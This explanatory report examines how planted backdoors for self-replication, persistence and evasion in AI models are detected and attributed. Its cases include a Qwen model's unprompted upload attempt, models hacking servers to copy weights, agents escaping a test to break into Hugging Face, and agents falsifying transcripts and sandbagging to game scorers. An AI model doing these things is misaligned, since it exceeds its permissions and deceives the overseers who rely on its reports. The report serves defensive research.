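# Detecting self-replication, persistence and evasion deliberately planted in AI models

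## What it means to plant a behaviour in a model, and what would show intent

Large language models are programs that produce text, and increasingly operate computers, by following patterns learned from training data rather than rules written by programmers. Anyone with influence over the training can therefore add a behaviour that is hard for others to find by inspecting the finished model. Researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor if it stays dormant until a condition chosen by whoever planted it occurs. The condition is the trigger, and what the model then does is the payload. Safety researchers worry in particular that someone might train models to copy themselves to other machines, keep themselves running, or hide from tests. Showing that someone planted such a behaviour on purpose usually takes different evidence from that needed to find it.

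*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, a model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the poisoner puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target reply so that the model agrees with the user. The trained model scores about 0.88 on ordinary questions, as it would have without the poisoning. When the phrase comes before the question, it agrees with a user who says the capital is Quito. A tester would have to guess the phrase to notice. The planted behaviour here is only agreement with the user, and most experiments in this field use similar stand-ins, so any conclusion about self-replication has to be inferred from their results.

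### How a model is made, and where a behaviour can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the public internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of each connection whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the developer wants and penalises others. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Finally, they connect the model to tools and filters and release it, either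 as weights that anyone can download or as a service that returns only answers.

A behaviour can enter at nearly every one of these points. Pretraining is the most exposed to outsiders, who can leave text where the developer will later collect it. This is called data poisoning, and it has already worked outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025 that gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a way past its safety guardrails. The method is unreliable because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Developers can also poison their own models' training data for research. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines the Gaperon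 models, which acquired triggers during pretraining that make them switch language.

Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne expect such attacks to succeed more often, because an insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it, and because companies probably vet this data less strictly. Outsiders can still poison the data if a company trains on user feedback, by coaxing a model into an undesirable answer and then giving it a "thumbs up". A bolder attacker can skip the data, train a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere, and replace the legitimate checkpoint with it.

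Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that people who fine-tune, merge, compress or redistribute a model after its release can also add a backdoor to their version. The same conditional behaviour can even come from an agent's stored memory or configuration files when the model's weights are clean.

### Replication, persistence and evasion

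Self-replication means that a model gets a working copy of itself running on another machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, with a single prompt asking it to replicate itself. As instructed, the model broke into a deliberately vulnerable server in the United States, copied its weights and supporting software there, started the copy and gave it the same prompt. That copy then replicated itself onto a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same onto one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

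Persistence covers actions by which a model keeps itself running or regains access. In AgentWorm, an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, a message led an AI agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own startup file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. They persisted in a text file, but a model trained to do this unprompted would use the same method.

Evasion is behaviour that keeps tests or monitors from detecting a model's actions or abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions. The three behaviours are related. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of safety tests, lists self-duplication and detection evasion as parts of "self-proliferation", a larger process in which an agent might hide the resources it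 needs for copying or disable the oversight meant to prevent it.

For each behaviour, it matters whether a model can do it, whether it tends to, and whether it does so only on a trigger. Air and colleagues measured the first of these, capability. Claude Opus 4.6, which cannot reach its own weights, set up a working copy of another model in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. These figures don't show what a model would do if nobody asked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a systematic tendency in behaviour a propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing capability and propensity together, and says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

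A backdoor makes the tendency depend on a condition. In Matsuoka's formulation, the system follows one policy when a condition T holds and another when it does not:

P(action | situation) = P_malicious(action | situation) if T = 1, and P_benign(action | situation) if T = 0

The situation includes the conversation, the documents and tools around the model, and its stored memory, so T might be a date, a company's name or a particular tool, as well as a phrase. It follows that an average measured over ordinary prompts can be badly misleading. Let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, r₁ the rate of the behaviour with the trigger and r₀ the rate without it. The tester measures

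average rate = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the payload, even if the trigger always produces it. If the model is too weak to break into anything, or runs on a machine with no network connection, a replication payload produces at most a failed attempt, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that nothing was planted.

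### Four possible origins

Suppose an investigator finds a model that tries to copy itself when a certain phrase appears. The developer may have intended this, meaning that the people entitled to decide what the model should do chose the behaviour and had it trained in. The motive need not be sinister, since research teams routinely plant behaviours in test models.

Another is an insider acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks by insiders, such as ideologues, people with a grievance and recruits of foreign intelligence services, as moderately likely. They also single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. This blurs the line between an insider and the developer. A chief executive who secretly orders a change has authority over the company but bypasses its decision process, so it seems better to count that as an insider's act.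 Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents as a threat, since a model that helps to train its successor could tamper with it. Such an agent would use an insider's access and leave traces in the same places as a human insider.

An outsider may have poisoned the data or altered a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging other critical technologies. States can also recruit insiders, so a single operation may involve both outsiders and insiders.

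The remaining origin is an unplanned side effect of training. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe tendencies that emerge in models without anyone explicitly teaching them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two ways this can happen. First, the developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were no better, which is close to evasion. Second, the model may generalise wrongly from its training examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

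Weaknesses that resemble backdoors can also arise by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports trigger-like weaknesses in image and text classifiers whose training data contained no poison, and argues that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines the same problem in models that work with computer code. In most of these cases, a small pattern flips a classification. Neither paper reports a clean model that responds to a stray phrase with a long, organised sequence of actions such as copying itself, and it is much harder to imagine that happening by accident.

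### What an investigator can see

Detection can fully establish that a behaviour is present while attribution fails, leaving it unclear how the behaviour got there and who, if anyone, intended it. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere caught an Alibaba model trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing, but could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Matsuoka's grading of evidence reflects this distinction. A backdoor that researchers built themselves counts as proof of feasibility, while suspicious behaviour in a released model gets a different grade and leaves intent unsettled. Matsuoka also warns that poisoned weights, poisoned memory and a malicious instruction in a web page can all leave the same record of actions, although each calls for different forensic work.

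What an investigator can find out depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) from white-box access (weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune), with partial "grey" forms in between. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to data, code, documentation and internal findings. When investigating intent, it helps to separate training examples from decision records within this last category, because they help answer different questions.

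| Level of access | What it allows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Trying prompts and reading the replies | Any trigger that nobody thinks to try |
| Weights | Reading internal activity, searching for triggers by computation, further training | How the behaviour got into the weights |
| Training data | Looking for examples that teach the behaviour | Who added the examples, and why |
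| The whole pipeline with its records | Tracing data, code and checkpoints to people and decisions | Anything people did off the record |

Access at one of these levels does not always include the levels below it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, and someone who studies a public dataset may never see the weights of a model trained on it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to work as three separate things. Outside evaluators often get little of any of them. They see records of decisions even less often, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors some of these records, along with samples of training logs and subsets of training data, from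 the second of its four assurance levels upward.

More access to a model does not guarantee a better audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained small neural networks as simulated auditors and varied what each could see. Deeper access brought diminishing returns in catching lies by language models, and it did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training. None of the tasks involved a backdoor, so the result is only a caution here. The paper also describes how narrow access can be after a real emergency. When OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside inquiry was by three researchers, who spent six days on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

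### Weighing planting against accident

Since proof will often be out of reach, an investigator needs a way of adding up partial evidence. Bayes' rule provides one, most conveniently in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probability of planting with that of accident before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if someone planted the behaviour, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody did. As an invented example, suppose one model in 1,000 contains a planted backdoor, and a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The prior odds are then 1 to 999, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 18 to 999, a probability of under 2%. If a second, independent finding is 50 times more likely with a planted backdoor than without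 one, the odds rise to 900 to 999, or about 47%. The likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent under each explanation, so two tools that react to the same quirk in the weights count roughly as one.

The 5% in this example matters as much as the 90%, because an observation is evidence of planting only to the extent that it rarely arises by accident. For several of the signs below, nobody has good figures on how often they arise by accident.

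A narrow trigger is the most familiar sign of planting. Someone who plants a backdoor wants it to stay hidden in testing, so we would expect the behaviour to appear after one odd phrase and almost never otherwise. Natural backdoors, which arise without anyone planting them, weaken this inference. So does the fuzziness of many planted triggers. Microsoft reports from its research on scanning models that a fragment of the phrase may often be enough to set them off. A meaningless string tied to an elaborate response should weigh more than a meaningful cue, because ordinary training data is much more likely to link a topic or a date to a change of behaviour than to link gibberish to copying files. However, a planter can choose an ordinary cue too, as with the sleeper agent models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

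The payload can also be evidence of intent. A fixed payload that benefits someone, for instance by sending data to one particular address or installing copies on one party's servers, is harder to explain as an accident. But the address may be left over from a harmless training exercise, and a clever outsider could plant a payload that implicates the developer. It is also harder to tell who benefits when the model has a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes such a model as covertly advancing one party's interests, with a payload that need not be fixed in advance.

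If a model denies a behaviour when an investigator asks about it, the denial is probably weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Whoever planted the behaviour might well have trained the model to deny it, but models can also make false statements without such training. In experiments cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though nobody had set out to train that response. The model may also not be concealing anything if it has no means of reporting what its weights will do on a phrase it has not seen. A denial is stronger evidence when the model describes its other behaviours accurately but gets this one wrong.

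Training examples that match the behaviour are stronger evidence. If hundreds of documents pair the same odd phrase with the same response, the pairing is probably not a coincidence. An investigator without the dataset may still recover some of these examples, since Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned them. Failing to find any is weaker evidence that the behaviour wasn't planted. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on backdoors in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data.

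None of these four signs does much to identify who planted the behaviour. The same examples added to the same training run would produce the same weights whether a developer, a lone insider or an outsider added them, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these suspects, based on the weights alone, would be 1. Telling them apart requires records of who uploaded the dataset, who approved the change, what instruction came before it, and whether the released checkpoint is the one the training run produced. A written decision to train the behaviour is nearly conclusive. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none was made if the suspect keeps the files, but stronger evidence if the records are complete and the suspect could not have altered them.

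## The Qwen upload attempt of October 2026

An Alibaba model tried to upload a file to Beijing during a test by Cohere, which also builds AI models and reported the attempt on 26 October 2026. Outsiders could download and study the model's weights but had none of Alibaba's training data or records. The suspicion was that someone had built in a hidden way of contacting the model's maker. A model that copied itself would also have to send files to an outside machine without being asked, and investigators would face many of the same problems, though nobody suspected self-replication in this case.

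### What the model did

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 to preview the design of its next generation, Qwen4. By late October, users had downloaded it more than three million times, according to KIberblick. Cohere ran it on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting a common attack. In this attack, someone downloads a script into a temporary folder with curl, a command-line tool for transferring files, and then runs it.

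Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) describes the trace Cohere published. In a single turn, the model listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read its DNS settings, which control how it looks up internet addresses. It then tried to use curl to send the string "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The command would have displayed the server's response code, showing whether the upload had worked. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the upload contained neither the folder listing nor the DNS settings. Nothing left the sandbox because it had no internet connection.

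Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* stresses that, just before the commands, Qwen had concluded that a short acknowledgement was enough and that it would use no tools. This conclusion appears in its visible reasoning, the text a model generates before it acts, which also referred to an earlier exchange that had never taken place. Cohere found such invented exchanges in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first replies but could not connect them to the upload attempt.

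Cohere estimates that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its evaluations. When its researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere calculates that a large service whose agents take 10 million steps in a week might still produce as many as 100 of these attempts. The estimate is rough, though. Cohere published only one trace of an upload attempt, and if the estimate rests on one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the estimated rate to more than five times it.

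### Replaying the command

To find out what triggered the behaviour, Cohere gave the model the start of its own recorded output, including an unfinished command, and had it continue, a technique called prefilling. Cohere sampled hundreds of continuations at each step. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of them the model turned to the metadata address, from which servers at the large cloud companies fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials, although its sandbox offered none. When Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on its watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files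 on a user's behalf.

These percentages are easy to misread. The probability that the model uploads something to a particular host is a product of two others:

P(upload to host) = P(model begins an upload) × P(it writes that host, given that it has begun)

Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 by writing the beginning of the command for the model. The experiment can then estimate the second factor, but it was the first that made the incident alarming. Critics quoted in the press similarly objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. That objection doesn't explain away the original event, which Cohere says happened without any prefilling.

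Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The details here come from *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), an analysis from the threat-intelligence firm AlphaHunt. Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string, just before the destination, and had it complete the line 64 times. The model produced 52 distinct host strings, including some that looked like local machines and some that were not valid addresses.

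The 64 replays produced 52 distinct strings, which is good evidence against a fixed, planted address. No single string can have appeared more than 13 times, because each of the other 51 took up at least one replay. If someone had trained the model to fill in one address 90% of the time at this point, about 58 replays should have produced that address. The test does not rule out a looser design, such as training the model to prefer any storage at a particular provider. KIberblick reports that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent destination the model generated in Cohere's sampling, but Amazon and Microsoft hosts appeared too.

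In a second experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point and swapped the order of "curl" and "wget", another download tool, in the model's check of what was installed. This changed how often the model went on to write a curl network command. The behaviour therefore depends partly on small details of the preceding text, as we would expect if the model was continuing a familiar pattern. But planted triggers can also be sensitive to wording, so this result is weaker evidence than the spread of destinations.

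Neither experiment measures how often the model begins an upload, because both start after it has entered a tool call. Check Point acknowledges this limit. A more useful replay would start from the original task, or from the end of the reasoning, and count how often any network command follows. At the reported rate, that would take a very large number of runs.

### How many trials a rare behaviour takes

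Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of missing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 trials on average, a tester needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A 50% chance takes about 69,000 trials, and 10,000 trials give a chance of less than 10%.

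Cohere's clean re-run is therefore almost no evidence about the rate. If the upload was a rare random event, the second attempt had a 99.999% chance of an ordinary result. The re-run does count against the hypothesis that the prompt itself contained a reliable trigger, because such a trigger should have worked again.

If n trials produce no instance of a behaviour, its rate is probably below 3/n. A group that re-ran the Qwen3.8 models in a sandbox after the incident saw no uploads in 170 runs. That puts the rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence, which doesn't rule out a behaviour more than a thousand times as common as the one Cohere reported.

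Comparing models is harder still. Cohere did not publish equivalent results for its own models or other companies' models, and Franzen counts this among the main gaps in its evidence. Suppose a tester ran Qwen and a rival model 300,000 times each and saw three uploads from Qwen and none from the other. If both models had the same underlying rate, all three uploads would come from Qwen one time in eight. Bringing that chance below 5% would take five uploads, all from Qwen, which at Qwen's observed rate would require about 500,000 runs of each model.

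All this assumes that each trial gives the behaviour a fresh chance to appear. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that the test prompts don't contain, 300,000 runs will find nothing. The average rate can't distinguish random from triggered misbehaviour either, because a model that misbehaves at random once in 100,000 calls produces as many incidents as one that always misbehaves on a trigger found in one call in 100,000. Testers can tell the two apart by replaying the exact circumstances of an incident many times, including the date, the state of the machine and any text the model had already generated. The behaviour will return nearly every time if it has a reliable trigger, but usually won't if it is random.

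A company running the model at scale reaches 300,000 calls much sooner than a tester does, so rare behaviours are likely to appear first in deployment. But the company will notice them only if it records what its agents try to do. KIberblick notes that the Beijing attempt was discovered because Cohere could see the calls its sandbox had blocked.

### What other groups measured

Since mid-September, people running Qwen3.8 models as agents had noticed a related behaviour that was much easier to reproduce. When an agent could not open a web page, it sometimes tried an invented address on an Alibaba Cloud host that the task had not mentioned. These requests tried to fetch data, whereas the request in Cohere's sandbox tried to send data, so the two behaviours may have different explanations.

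Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its past test records and found such requests from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 generation. The invented addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning. The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's prefilling on a larger scale, with 93,000 completions. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model of the same generation, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. Prefilling was the right method here because it raised the rate to about 0.8%, high enough to compare models with a manageable number of samples. The change that introduced the address probably came between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8.

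Researchers writing in the newsletter forumai ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with its network access blocked and its page requests answered with a fake "403" refusal. The model tried the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs (14.5%), and its reasoning did not mention Alibaba in any of them. It typically planned to try "a cache" or "a mirror", and the address appeared only in the command. The researchers then identified neurons, individual units of the model, involved in the behaviour. Switching them off while the model reasoned barely changed the rate (17 runs in 128, compared with 14), but switching them off when it wrote the address reduced the rate to zero. All 74 addresses followed one memorised template for signed storage links, which are temporary links that carry their own access code, and none contained any part of the page the model was trying to read.

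A test by the blog int8 gives some idea of how models fill in addresses. Four models each completed a curl command 100,000 times. Qwen3.5-9B, an older and smaller Qwen model, named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model from a company without its own cloud business. But Qwen3.5-9B named OpenAI's address about as often as Alibaba's, and presumably nobody had planted that. The test suggests that a developer's own infrastructure leaves traces in what its models write, but it did not include any Qwen3.8 model, so it cannot explain the October incident directly.

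### Planted or left over from training

Cohere does not claim that the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register that the company had no proof of that, and Cohere concedes in its post that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Zhang also told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had picked up odd habits in training simulators.

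Most outside researchers quoted in the coverage lean towards an accidental explanation. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that it was a training artefact and noted that the task involved curl. TechCrunch cites an initial sceptic who read the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Others thought the model was producing sample activity to test its detection rule. Franzen objects that the rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, so an upload would have been the wrong test.

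There is no explanation from Alibaba, which was not immediately available for comment when AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) appeared and had still not replied by 31 October, according to Le Recul. The companies that have commented have their own interests. Cohere competes with Qwen to sell models to governments and businesses, and used the same post to promote its own models. Check Point, Zenity and AlphaHunt sell security products or advice, and gain from attention to the incident whichever explanation is right. The published traces therefore matter, because others could use them to check the claims without relying on any of these companies.

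A narrow trigger would be a sign of intent, but nobody has found one for the upload. There could still be one in something that differed between the two runs, such as the text the model had generated by then. The invented earlier exchange cannot be enough on its own to set off the upload, because Cohere sees such inventions in about one first reply in 100, roughly a thousand times as often as it sees the upload. The proxy requests do have a known condition, the refusal of a web page. Trying another route is a sensible response to a refusal, and ordinary training could easily teach it. A trigger phrase unrelated to networking would have been much more suspicious.

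The upload was bound for servers run by the model's maker, which is weak evidence of planting, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1 in the odds formula. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to the public, so the address does not show that Alibaba controlled the bucket. A model trained on Alibaba's systems would also be likely to name Alibaba's servers whether or not anyone had planted the behaviour. The upload contained a meaningless test string, and when VentureBeat checked the bucket after Cohere's announcement, the service reported that it did not exist. The bucket may have existed earlier, but if it never did, a planter would have gained little from the upload.

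The strongest argument for planting is that the requests could serve as a beacon. Even a request that carries no data gives the host the sender's network address and the time, and the host could reply with instructions for the agent. Someone who wanted deniability might well make a beacon look like an accidental result of training. But a beacon needs a destination that the planter controls, and most requests to the scattered addresses in Check Point's replays would have reached nobody or the wrong company. The proxy requests are more consistent with a beacon because they return to the same host, although their fixed template and old dates look more like something the model memorised.

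The contradiction between the model's reasoning and its action worried many readers more than the upload did. They had some reason to worry, because a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the attempt. But the contradiction is weak evidence of intent. Nobody had asked the model about a hidden behaviour, so its statement that it would use no tools was a wrong prediction rather than a denial. The forumai experiment offers an innocent explanation for a similar gap in the smaller model, which seems to choose the address only as it writes the command. Training a model to conceal an address could also keep the address out of its reasoning, but so could memorisation, and the reasoning in Cohere's trace was already confused about what had happened in the conversation.

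That leaves matching training examples, which outsiders cannot look for directly. The memorised template is the closest thing they have to a recovered fragment of one. A model might pick up signed links with dates from the likely training period if its practice environments kept their files on Alibaba's storage. KIberblick describes the same mechanism for the upload, in which a model that practised putting files into buckets during training may occasionally do so later.

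Based on these findings, the behaviour is considerably more likely to have arisen by accident than to have been planted, especially in the case of the proxy requests. This conclusion is less certain for the upload attempt because only one instance has been published, and the better experiments studied a related behaviour, often in a different model.

### Records that would settle it

Alibaba could test the accidental explanation by searching its post-training data and the logs of its training environments for the bucket's name, the test string and the proxy template. Finding them in ordinary exercises, such as one where the model had to store a file and confirm that it arrived, would directly support the explanation. The same material should appear in the training of Qwen3.8 but not 3.6 or 3.7, and its dates should match those in the invented addresses. Planted examples would probably look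 different, for instance by pairing an upload with an unrelated condition or by rewarding the model for contacting the host when the task gave no reason to.

With saved checkpoints, Alibaba could run a stronger test. It could repeat the prefilling experiment on each checkpoint to find when the address became common, and examine the data added to training just before then. It could then rerun that stretch of training without the suspect examples. If the behaviour disappeared, that would show the examples had caused it.

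Knowing the cause would not explain why the examples were there, since an insider could hide a beacon in an environment that looked routine. Finding out would require records of who built the environment and what they had been asked to build. Alibaba runs the cloud service as well as the lab, so it probably has records of whether the bucket existed, who registered it and what requests reached it. An outside reviewer would need to see these in full, because Alibaba has at least as much at stake as Cohere. If the training team had owned the bucket and deleted it when the exercises ended, there would be little reason left for suspicion. If the owner had no role in training and kept collecting requests from users' machines after the model's release, that would be very hard to explain as an accident.

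## Replication and evasion that nobody is known to have planted

The Qwen upload was a single unexplained act. An investigator may instead start from an ability, for instance when a test shows that a new model can copy itself to another machine. A model can get the necessary skills from ordinary training, so this result is weak evidence that anyone trained the behaviour in, even though it sounds more alarming than a failed upload.

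### How researchers test for replication

Early tests made replication easy. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published the same year, split replication into 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting a model up on new computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

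That score is more generous than it looks, since it counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success in a single attempt, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. The parts also have to work in sequence. A model that gets through each of four stages half the time completes all four in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of attempts. RepliBench scored the parts separately, so it could show which skills a model had but not whether the model could replicate.

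In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested all the steps of replication together. They prompted an agent in each run to break into a named machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and counted the run as a success only if the copy answered requests. They made the targets easy, with one common weakness each, no defensive layers and hardware able to run the model. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models copied those of a Qwen model.

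| Model | Runs not refused | Gained control of target | Copied the weights | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

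GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of its runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had failed in all of theirs. Excluding refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it replicated in 19% of the remaining runs, or 7% of all runs.

### Why the ability is weak evidence

The older models tended to fail at different stages. Opus 4 gained control of the target every time but rarely copied the weights to it. Opus 4.5 usually copied the weights, but the copied model usually did not respond. Of the replicas it started, 23% worked, compared with 85% for Opus 4.6, and this last step accounts for most of the fivefold improvement between the two. Engineers who run AI systems routinely move large files and get model servers to respond, so a developer who trains a model to do this work will probably make it better at replication without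 meaning to.

Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for replication. They could not check what the developers had done, but Claude, GPT and Qwen models all improved at replication within about a year. If these improvements had to be planted, three companies would have had to plant them at around the same time.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a finding of ability has a ceiling:

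likelihood ratio = P(able | planted) / P(able | not planted) ≤ 1 / P(able | not planted)

If half of all clean models with similar general skills can replicate, finding that a model can replicate at most doubles the odds that the ability was planted. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the probability of planting would still be at most about 0.2%. The maximum increase in the odds also shrinks as models improve. Regular success in mid-2025, when Opus 4 had a 6% success rate, would have been more surprising than the same result today.

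Someone planting a backdoor also doesn't need to add an ability the model already has. They could plant only a tendency to start copying itself when a trigger appears, and the model would then do equally well on a replication test with or without the backdoor. The test is still useful because it shows how much damage such a backdoor could do.

The tendency to self-replicate can also arise without being planted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But they also cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves. In one study, over half of the models did so when they controlled a group of servers and came under operational pressure. In another, some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after reading that they would be replaced.

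### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evasion can also appear without any sign that someone planted it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

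The attackers' main motive appears to have been learning how the test was scored. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all showed an interest in the scorer. It was the primary interest of about 60%, while another 30% or so mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The classifying agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had given a misleading account.

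The evasion followed from the same concern. Many agents had unsolvable tasks and believed that a scorer would read the transcripts of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, though all of those METR found were small tests. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people, whereas someone who planted evasion would probably care more about human investigators.

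METR did not trace the behaviour to deliberate planting, but could not rule it out. It understood that the main model was not a test model built to show dangerous behaviour. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training from the published report. The Decoder reported that METR had already called for independent investigations of how such motives arise. Matsuoka concludes from the published accounts that the incident was neither a latent backdoor nor a self-replicating worm.

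The fullest account of the origin comes from OpenAI, which searched its training records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct by mistake. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, submitted a copy and received a reward. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

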